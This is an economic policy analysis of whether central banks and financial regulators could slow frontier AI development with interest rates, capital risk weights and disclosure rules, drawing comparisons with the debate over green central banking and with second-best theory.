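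California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has put its oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, so a financial regulator will apply a direct AI rule. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. None of the three states appears to limit the pace of AI development.

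| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Affects pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | No |
| California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Not yet | No |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | No | Only in an emergency |
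| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | No | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's compute minimums | Proposed August 2026 | No | Yes |

States can also weaken their own AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it, replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

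### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary. Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

In Gan's model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces danger enough to outweigh the loss from arriving later. With three developers racing, the month must lower cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the better odds of winning the market by arriving early. The Accord does not change those odds, so the incentive to race stays the same.

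The 7.5 comes from a modeling choice, not a measurement. Gan set the strength of competition so that developers in the model would choose to put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. In his milder case, with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the required reduction is 1.7 percent, still about seven times the reduction needed under a common rule.

The audits could still make AI safer. But if they made safety research more productive, developers in the model would race faster, cancelling 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Writing the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

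### Pacing proposals and Congress

Calls to slow down AI development became common in 2026, but none of the proposals is binding. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The same month, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several rival companies supported him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

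The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a safety agency.

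Neither had passed by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill they passed. A tax is easier to pass because the Senate can use a procedure called budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority (Faivre and Cen), but the president could still veto it.

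Enforcement can also begin years after a law passes. A reader of the AI Futures Project post estimated that an enforceable federal rule would take four to six years, including the time to write the law, set up an agency and consult the public. That is one person's guess, but companies did not file their first reports under the 2010 conflict minerals law until 2014. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts put fully automated coding between 2027 and 2030. By the reader's estimate, a process that began in January 2027 would produce a working rule between 2031 and 2033, after the period in which the AI Futures Project thinks it would matter most.

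Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. A serious enough AI incident might have the same effect. The July attack on Hugging Face had not done so by December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states writing their own rules in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

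## The case for using the tools that exist

Someone who fears AI could agree that interest rates, capital requirements and disclosure rules suit the problem badly, and still want financial authorities to use them until something better exists. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. A strong version of it has four premises:

1. Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years.
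2. Direct AI rules will come after that, or never.
3. Financial tools push in the right direction, because a higher cost of capital means less compute and slower progress.
4. The benefit exceeds the harm to everyone else.

If all four are true, financial authorities should apparently act now and stop once better rules are ready. This conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that acting now will not further delay those rules.

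### A near danger and a late law

People disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can check the 75 percent probability in Gan's scenario against experience. Supporters can reply that a much smaller probability would still justify a precaution. That is reasonable if the precaution does little harm, so the argument depends mostly on its side effects.

Timing is also a problem, because a slow tool can do less about a nearer danger. In Ma and Zimmermann's data, most effects of a rate rise on innovation took two years or more to appear, so a rise in January 2027 would have its main effect in 2029 or later. That would be too late for a danger that came in 2028, and by 2035 even a direct rule that took six years would be ready. The argument therefore works best for a danger that arrives between about 2029 and 2033, which is quite possible but a narrower claim than "soon".

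The best objection to the second premise is that legislatures can act within days after a shock. Supporters can answer that the shock might be the catastrophe, or that a law written in a panic would be bad. But bank rules are also slow. International regulators agreed on the last part of the Basel III capital rules in 2017, and American regulators had still not put it into force eight years later. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon, but the full effect takes years.

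Governments also choose the people who run financial authorities. Varoufakis (2021), in *Central bank independence is a myth. What about green central banking?*, saw interest in green central banking as a sign that people who cared about the climate had given up on elected governments. Advocates of AI limits might not get far by going around the government, since a president who opposed such limits would be unlikely to nominate a Fed chairman who wanted to impose them through interest rates.

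### What second best allows

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for using its resources as well as possible, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. This result, known as the theory of second best, explains why a common objection to using financial policy for AI safety is not always right. The objection is that each authority should do its own job, so the central bank should look after inflation, the supervisor should look after banks, and action on AI should wait for an AI law.

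Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives an example with three goods that consumers value equally. The government taxes one of them at 10 percent and cannot change this, so shoppers buy too little of it and too much of the other two. The best available response is a 4.8 percent tax on a second good, which corrects some of the damage. A second tax above 9.8 percent leaves people worse off than no second tax.

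In the AI case, the problem that nobody can fix is the missing AI rule. Developers do not pay for the danger they create for others, so AI probably attracts too much investment, and a financial authority might do some good by discouraging that investment a little. Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's Executive Board applied the theory this way to climate policy. *From market neutrality to market efficiency* (Schnabel, 2021) argues that the fear of worsening other market failures cannot justify doing nothing, because leaving one failure unaddressed is suboptimal.

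This goes further than the theorem. Lipsey and Lancaster removed the general presumption in favour of following the usual rules, but did not replace it with one in favour of intervening. According to Lipsey, a policymaker needs specific knowledge of the market and its links to others. A policymaker who knows the direction of the best setting can gain by taking a small step towards it.

When the direction is unknown, however, moving can be worse on average than staying put. Suppose the best setting is two units away, equally likely to be above or below the present one, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Staying put gives a loss of 4. Moving up one unit gives a loss of 1 if the guess is right and 9 if it is wrong, or 5 on average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used reasoning like this to defend keeping to the textbook rules. Lipsey replies that this reasoning only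 supports keeping whatever policy is already in place, and that even this presumption fails once the loss stops growing so steeply with distance.

The direction of the effect is fairly clear for the pace of capability but unknown for the safety share. Supporters could make delay their only objective, and Lipsey's *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) recommends objectives narrower than the welfare of the whole community. But supporters would then have to show separately that delay makes catastrophe less likely.

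The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. In the simplest estimate, a one-point rise in the cost of capital lowers the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by 0.4 points if safety research continues as before. If the developer instead makes all its cuts in safety research, Gan's equations imply that the probability rises by several points. If that increase is 5 points, the policy does harm on average unless the chance of the developer responding this way is below about 7 percent. The enormous stakes do not strengthen the case for the policy, because they increase the possible loss as well as the possible gain.

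### How far Brainard's result goes

Brainard's argument for using every available instrument when their effects are uncertain seems to offer better support. In the earlier invented example, the blunt tool reduced the expected squared miss by half without a direct limit, but by only a sixth alongside one. It therefore helps most when no direct rule exists, which is the situation supporters describe.

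Those figures leave out side effects. If the earlier side effect on inflation is included with the same weight, the blunt tool's best setting drops from 6 units to about 1.1, and the expected loss then falls only from 144 to 131.

The example also assumed that each unit delays AI by a month. If we instead use the simple estimate that a one-point rate rise delays AI by six days, and keep the same relative uncertainty, the best policy is to raise the rate a quarter of a point more than inflation requires, which would delay AI by about a day and a half. Brainard's result therefore supports using the tool, but only to a very small extent.

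### The dispute over green central banking

Economists have had much the same argument about climate change. Most agree that the right instrument is a price on carbon, through a tax or tradable permits, but governments have been slow to adopt one that covers all emissions. Campaigners and some economists therefore asked central banks to favour cleaner companies when they bought bonds or lent to banks.

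Some opponents based their case on Tinbergen's rule. Crampton (2019), in *Central banking*, compared using bank regulation for climate goals to a plan for rebuilding Christchurch after its earthquakes. The city's planners wanted to limit building heights because they thought people would be afraid of tall buildings, but they would have allowed extra height for those with a high environmental rating. Crampton asked whether rooftop solar panels would make anyone feel safer. In his view, bank regulation that tries to change companies' climate practices becomes less about sound banks and may fail at both goals. A lower risk weight for AI developers with good safety records would be open to the same question.

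Willem Buiter, a former chief economist of Citigroup, made a similar point in *The case against green central banking* (The Jordan Times, 2021). He saw no spare instruments in monetary policy or financial regulation. He argued that capital requirements have a comparative advantage in keeping banks sound, as carbon taxes do in cutting emissions, and that financial and climate risks are not perfectly correlated. This is close to Mundell's rule for pairing instruments with targets.

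Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, argued in the Bundesbank's *Combating climate change* (2020) that a central bank has to buy fewer bonds when inflation rises, even though the need to cut emissions remains. He also thought penalising or subsidising industries was a job for elected governments. The economist John Cochrane challenged the ECB to calculate by how many degrees its bond buying would lower global temperatures. He expected the policy to end central banks' independence without helping the climate.

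The opponents disagreed about market neutrality, the principle that a central bank should buy company bonds roughly in proportion to the market. Weidmann defended it, but Buiter, in *When central banks go green*, called an objection based on it "vacuous" because the EU treaty does not mention the principle.

Supporters attacked the principle of market neutrality. Large companies in polluting industries issue more bonds, so a central bank that buys in proportion to the market buys a lot of theirs. According to Fundación BBVA (2021), the economist Monika Piazzesi found from data on the ECB's purchases that the bank had unintentionally favoured the most polluting firms. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Green Central Banking* (2022) called market neutrality a way of hiding subsidies to carbon. Others doubted that carbon pricing, the direct instrument, would be enough. *Central Banks and Climate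 Policy* (Masciandaro and Russo, 2022) cites Emanuele Campiglio among those who think carbon pricing suffers from market failures of its own and want central banks to help.

Lucrezia Reichlin, a former head of research at the ECB, gave the best answer to the Tinbergen objection in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate. She argued that modern central banks have more than one instrument, so they can raise interest rates against inflation and still run targeted green policies. In 2021, for example, Hungary's central bank lent banks 300 billion forints (about $825 million) interest-free, on condition that they passed the money on to households building or buying energy-efficient homes. Japan and China have similar schemes.

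Reichlin is right to count the size of a central bank's bond holdings and the mix of companies in them as separate instruments, because the bank can set them separately. But changing the mix may have no effect, even though the bank can do it independently of its policy interest rate. *Whatever it takes to save the planet* models a central bank that buys green bonds instead of ordinary ones. If investors treat the two as interchangeable, they sell the bank their green bonds and hold the ordinary ones, and neither bond's interest rate changes.

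### What the ECB tried

The ECB started to favour greener companies in its bond purchases on 1 October 2022. It scored companies on their emissions, reduction targets and disclosures, according to GlobalCapital's *To help the climate, ECB must go transparent*. It had bought €344 billion of corporate bonds under one programme and €44 billion under another. By then it was only replacing bonds that matured, so it bought few. The campaign group Positive Money Europe calculated in *The ECB finally adopts green rules for its monetary policy* that the rules applied to 5.87 percent of the ECB's balance sheet.

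Schnabel herself argued in January 2023 that the measures would not be enough to meet the bank's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, according to The National Law Review's *ECB Board Member Proposes Intensification of Climate-Related Action*. The available results mostly describe the bonds the ECB held, which are easier to measure than the emissions it prevented. No central bank seems to have given Cochrane the estimate in degrees that he asked for.

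Weidmann's warning about timing then came true. Inflation rose, and the ECB stopped replacing maturing bonds under its main programme in July 2023 and under its pandemic programme at the end of 2024, leaving it with no purchases to tilt. The Bank of England had planned a milder version that would favour cleaner companies within each industry, but not cleaner industries over dirtier ones. But it had sold nearly all its corporate bonds by mid-2023.

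In July 2025 the ECB announced a different measure, to start in the second half of 2026. When banks borrow from the ECB, they pledge assets as security, and the ECB would assign a lower value to corporate bonds that the shift away from fossil fuels might make riskier. The surviving measure is meant to protect the ECB from losses, which is one of its ordinary goals, and any effect on emissions is a by-product.

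### Where AI differs from the climate

Some differences between climate and AI strengthen the case for using financial tools on AI. Europe already had a carbon price when the ECB acted, whereas no rule in force limits the pace of AI. Fuest (2021) argued that extra monetary measures are counterproductive where carbon prices are adequate, because they stop emissions from falling where it is cheapest to cut them. That objection doesn't apply to AI until there is an adequate AI rule. *Greening the central bank balance sheet or not* quotes the view that climate change is a structural problem, while green bond buying is a temporary tool. A temporary tool might be enough for an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months.

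Other differences weaken the case. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so a cut by one company always helps a little. But if one AI developer slows down and a rival builds the same model just as soon, the delay may be worth very little. Climate policy can also move money from coal to wind power, but capability research and safety research usually happen inside the same company, on the same chips.

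This would defeat an AI version of Hungary's loans. Suppose a central bank lent a developer $1 billion at no interest for safety research. A developer that already planned to spend $1 billion on safety could use the loan for that and put its own $1 billion into capability research. Its safety budget would be the same, and it would have more compute to build stronger models.

Masciandaro and Russo find the same problem in their model of green central banking, where emissions equal output minus abatement, the pollution that companies clean up. If cheap money raises output by 3 units and abatement by 2, emissions rise by 1. In the model, a central bank free of political pressure still meets its targets for inflation and credit, but it is certain to reduce emissions only if all the money goes to abatement. Masciandaro and Russo doubt that central banks can ensure this, because they monitor banks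 and not the companies that borrow from them. With AI, central banks would have to monitor how a company divides its chips.

### Rebound

If a financial tool works only for a while, developers may make up some of the lost time afterwards. They can save cash to buy chips later, and researchers short of compute can still collect ideas to test. In Gan's model, compute matters most near the end of the period, when it is most plentiful, so a later surge can undo much of an early cut. The table applies his equations to a 25 percent cut in research compute.

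| Research compute | Length of period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% below normal throughout | 19.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 25% below for 12 months, then normal | 18.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 25% below for 12 months, then 25% above | 18.2 months | 0.2 months |

In the last case, developers would go through the most dangerous stage about 13 percent faster than if nobody had intervened. The rebound would be larger if the equations included the stored-up ideas.

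Rebound is an even bigger problem for a badly designed direct rule. If a government banned capability research for a year but let developers keep buying chips, they would restart with four times as much compute. By the same equations, the ban would delay the end of the period by only 5.2 months. A financial tool has an advantage here because it reduces chip purchases and so leaves fewer idle chips.

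Supporters could also propose keeping the tool in place until a direct rule was ready, then loosening it gradually. A bank supervisor could promise that, but a central bank could not, because it would have to cut rates whenever inflation fell too low.

### Rich rivals and foreign ones

The first dangerous model arrives when the fastest developer builds it. Suppose three developers are equally close to building one, and higher interest rates slow two of them by 18 days but do not affect the third, which has plenty of cash. The first dangerous model still arrives on the same day, and the third developer gains an 18-day lead. Developers with state backing could be unaffected too, since a government can lend to them at any rate it chooses.

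An 18-day lead would probably not change much. The objection that the tool helps foreign rivals becomes serious only when the tool is strong. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about a year behind American ones, so a 12-month delay that applied only to Americans would close the gap. A tool too weak to help foreign rivals would also not delay AI by much.

Data centre construction can also move abroad. A developer can keep its staff at home and rent chips in a country where credit is cheaper. A direct AI rule could still apply to that developer, but a surcharge on domestic bank loans would not affect the data centre. It might stay there even after the surcharge ended, because finished data centres are unlikely to be moved. Auditors enforcing a later compute limit would then have to do some of their work abroad. American interest rates are harder to escape, because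 companies in many other countries also borrow in dollars.

### Whether a stopgap delays the real rule

A stopgap might let politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. Weidmann quoted the economist Jean Tirole's remark that "our moral duty is to eliminate coal, not to pretend we do". But AI companies might also dislike the clumsy tool so much that they ask for a clear rule in its place.

Even a small effect on the chances of a direct rule would matter more than the delay from the stopgap itself. The compute minimums that the AI Futures Project proposed would delay AI by about 10 months, while a one-point rate rise would delay it by about 0.19 months in the simplest estimate. If the rise made the direct rule even 2 percentage points less likely, the expected delay would be shorter than with no rise. If the rise instead delayed AI by about a month, the highest estimate, the break-even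 point would be 10 percentage points. For a capital surcharge that delays AI by 0.4 days, it is about 0.13 points.

A stopgap that made the rule 2 points more likely would double its value. Europe's experience does not settle whether a stopgap makes a rule more or less likely. Weidmann complained in 2020 that the EU's carbon market covered less than half of its emissions and left out transport and buildings. The EU agreed in 2023 to set up a second carbon market for heating and road fuels, so the ECB's green purchases evidently did not prevent stronger climate policy. But few voters can have noticed those purchases, and a deliberate rise in mortgage rates to slow AI would get far more attention.

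### Four conditions

These objections suggest a test for using a tool that matches its target badly.

- **Known direction.** Without it, second best gives no reason to move.
- **Useful size.** The effect should be worth the trouble of organising it and the risk to better rules. A month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario from 75 to about 73 percent, and a month seems a fair minimum.
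- **A free instrument to offset the side effects.** Otherwise the authority gives up its own target.
- **Easy reversal.** A stopgap should end when a direct rule starts.

| Tool | Direction | Size | Free offsetting instrument | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Slower pace; safety share unknown | About a month per point at best | The government's budget, in principle | Quick to decide, slow to work |
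| Higher risk weight on AI loans | Slower pace or no effect; safety share unknown | From under a day to about a week | None that fits well | Easy on paper, but lending may not return |
| Disclosure of compute and incidents | Better information; effect on pace unclear | Tiny as a brake, possibly large as a measurement | Hardly needed | Easy |

The effect of interest rates comes close to the size needed only under the highest estimate, and that effect takes about three years to develop fully. A government could offset some of the harm by spending more or taxing less while the central bank kept rates high. Total employment might then hold up, though house builders would still suffer. But Congress sets the American budget, and its slowness is the reason for wanting a stopgap.

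A higher risk weight on AI loans clearly fails on size. Its main side effect is that ordinary businesses may lose loans because banks run short of capital. A central bank could lend to banks cheaply on condition that they lent to those businesses, much as Hungary's central bank did for housing. That would give banks more money to lend but not more capital, so it would not solve the problem.

Of the existing tools, disclosure does best, provided it is used to measure AI development and not to slow it. It could support a direct rule instead of competing with it, and outside evaluators could reduce the risk that developers test less.

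### Slower AI as a by-product

A more modest proposal is that regulators should keep to their own targets and accept any slowing of AI that results. The Fed would raise rates because of inflation, and supervisors would raise risk weights because loans had become riskier. Neither would have a target for AI, so the proposal is consistent with Tinbergen's rule. It also passes the test easily, because regulators would have accepted the side effects anyway.

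But regulators are supposed to do this already, so the proposal matters only if they would otherwise treat AI gently. Fed officials might keep rates too low for fear of bursting the AI boom, or because they want American companies to win. If that kept the rate one percentage point below what inflation required, AI would arrive about six days sooner by the simple estimate. A government might also rescue data-centre lenders that had made bad loans, which would encourage more such lending.

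Bond buying is a less obvious example. If a central bank resumed buying corporate bonds in a recession and followed market neutrality, it could buy a lot of AI debt, just as the ECB bought the bonds of polluters. Leaving that debt out would at least avoid a new subsidy, although other investors might buy the AI bonds instead.

The by-product can also work against AI safety. Good supervision makes a financial crisis less likely, and a crisis is one of the few financial events that could stop AI investment abruptly. If the economy weakened, the Fed would have to cut rates to protect jobs, and developers could borrow more cheaply however dangerous their models had become.
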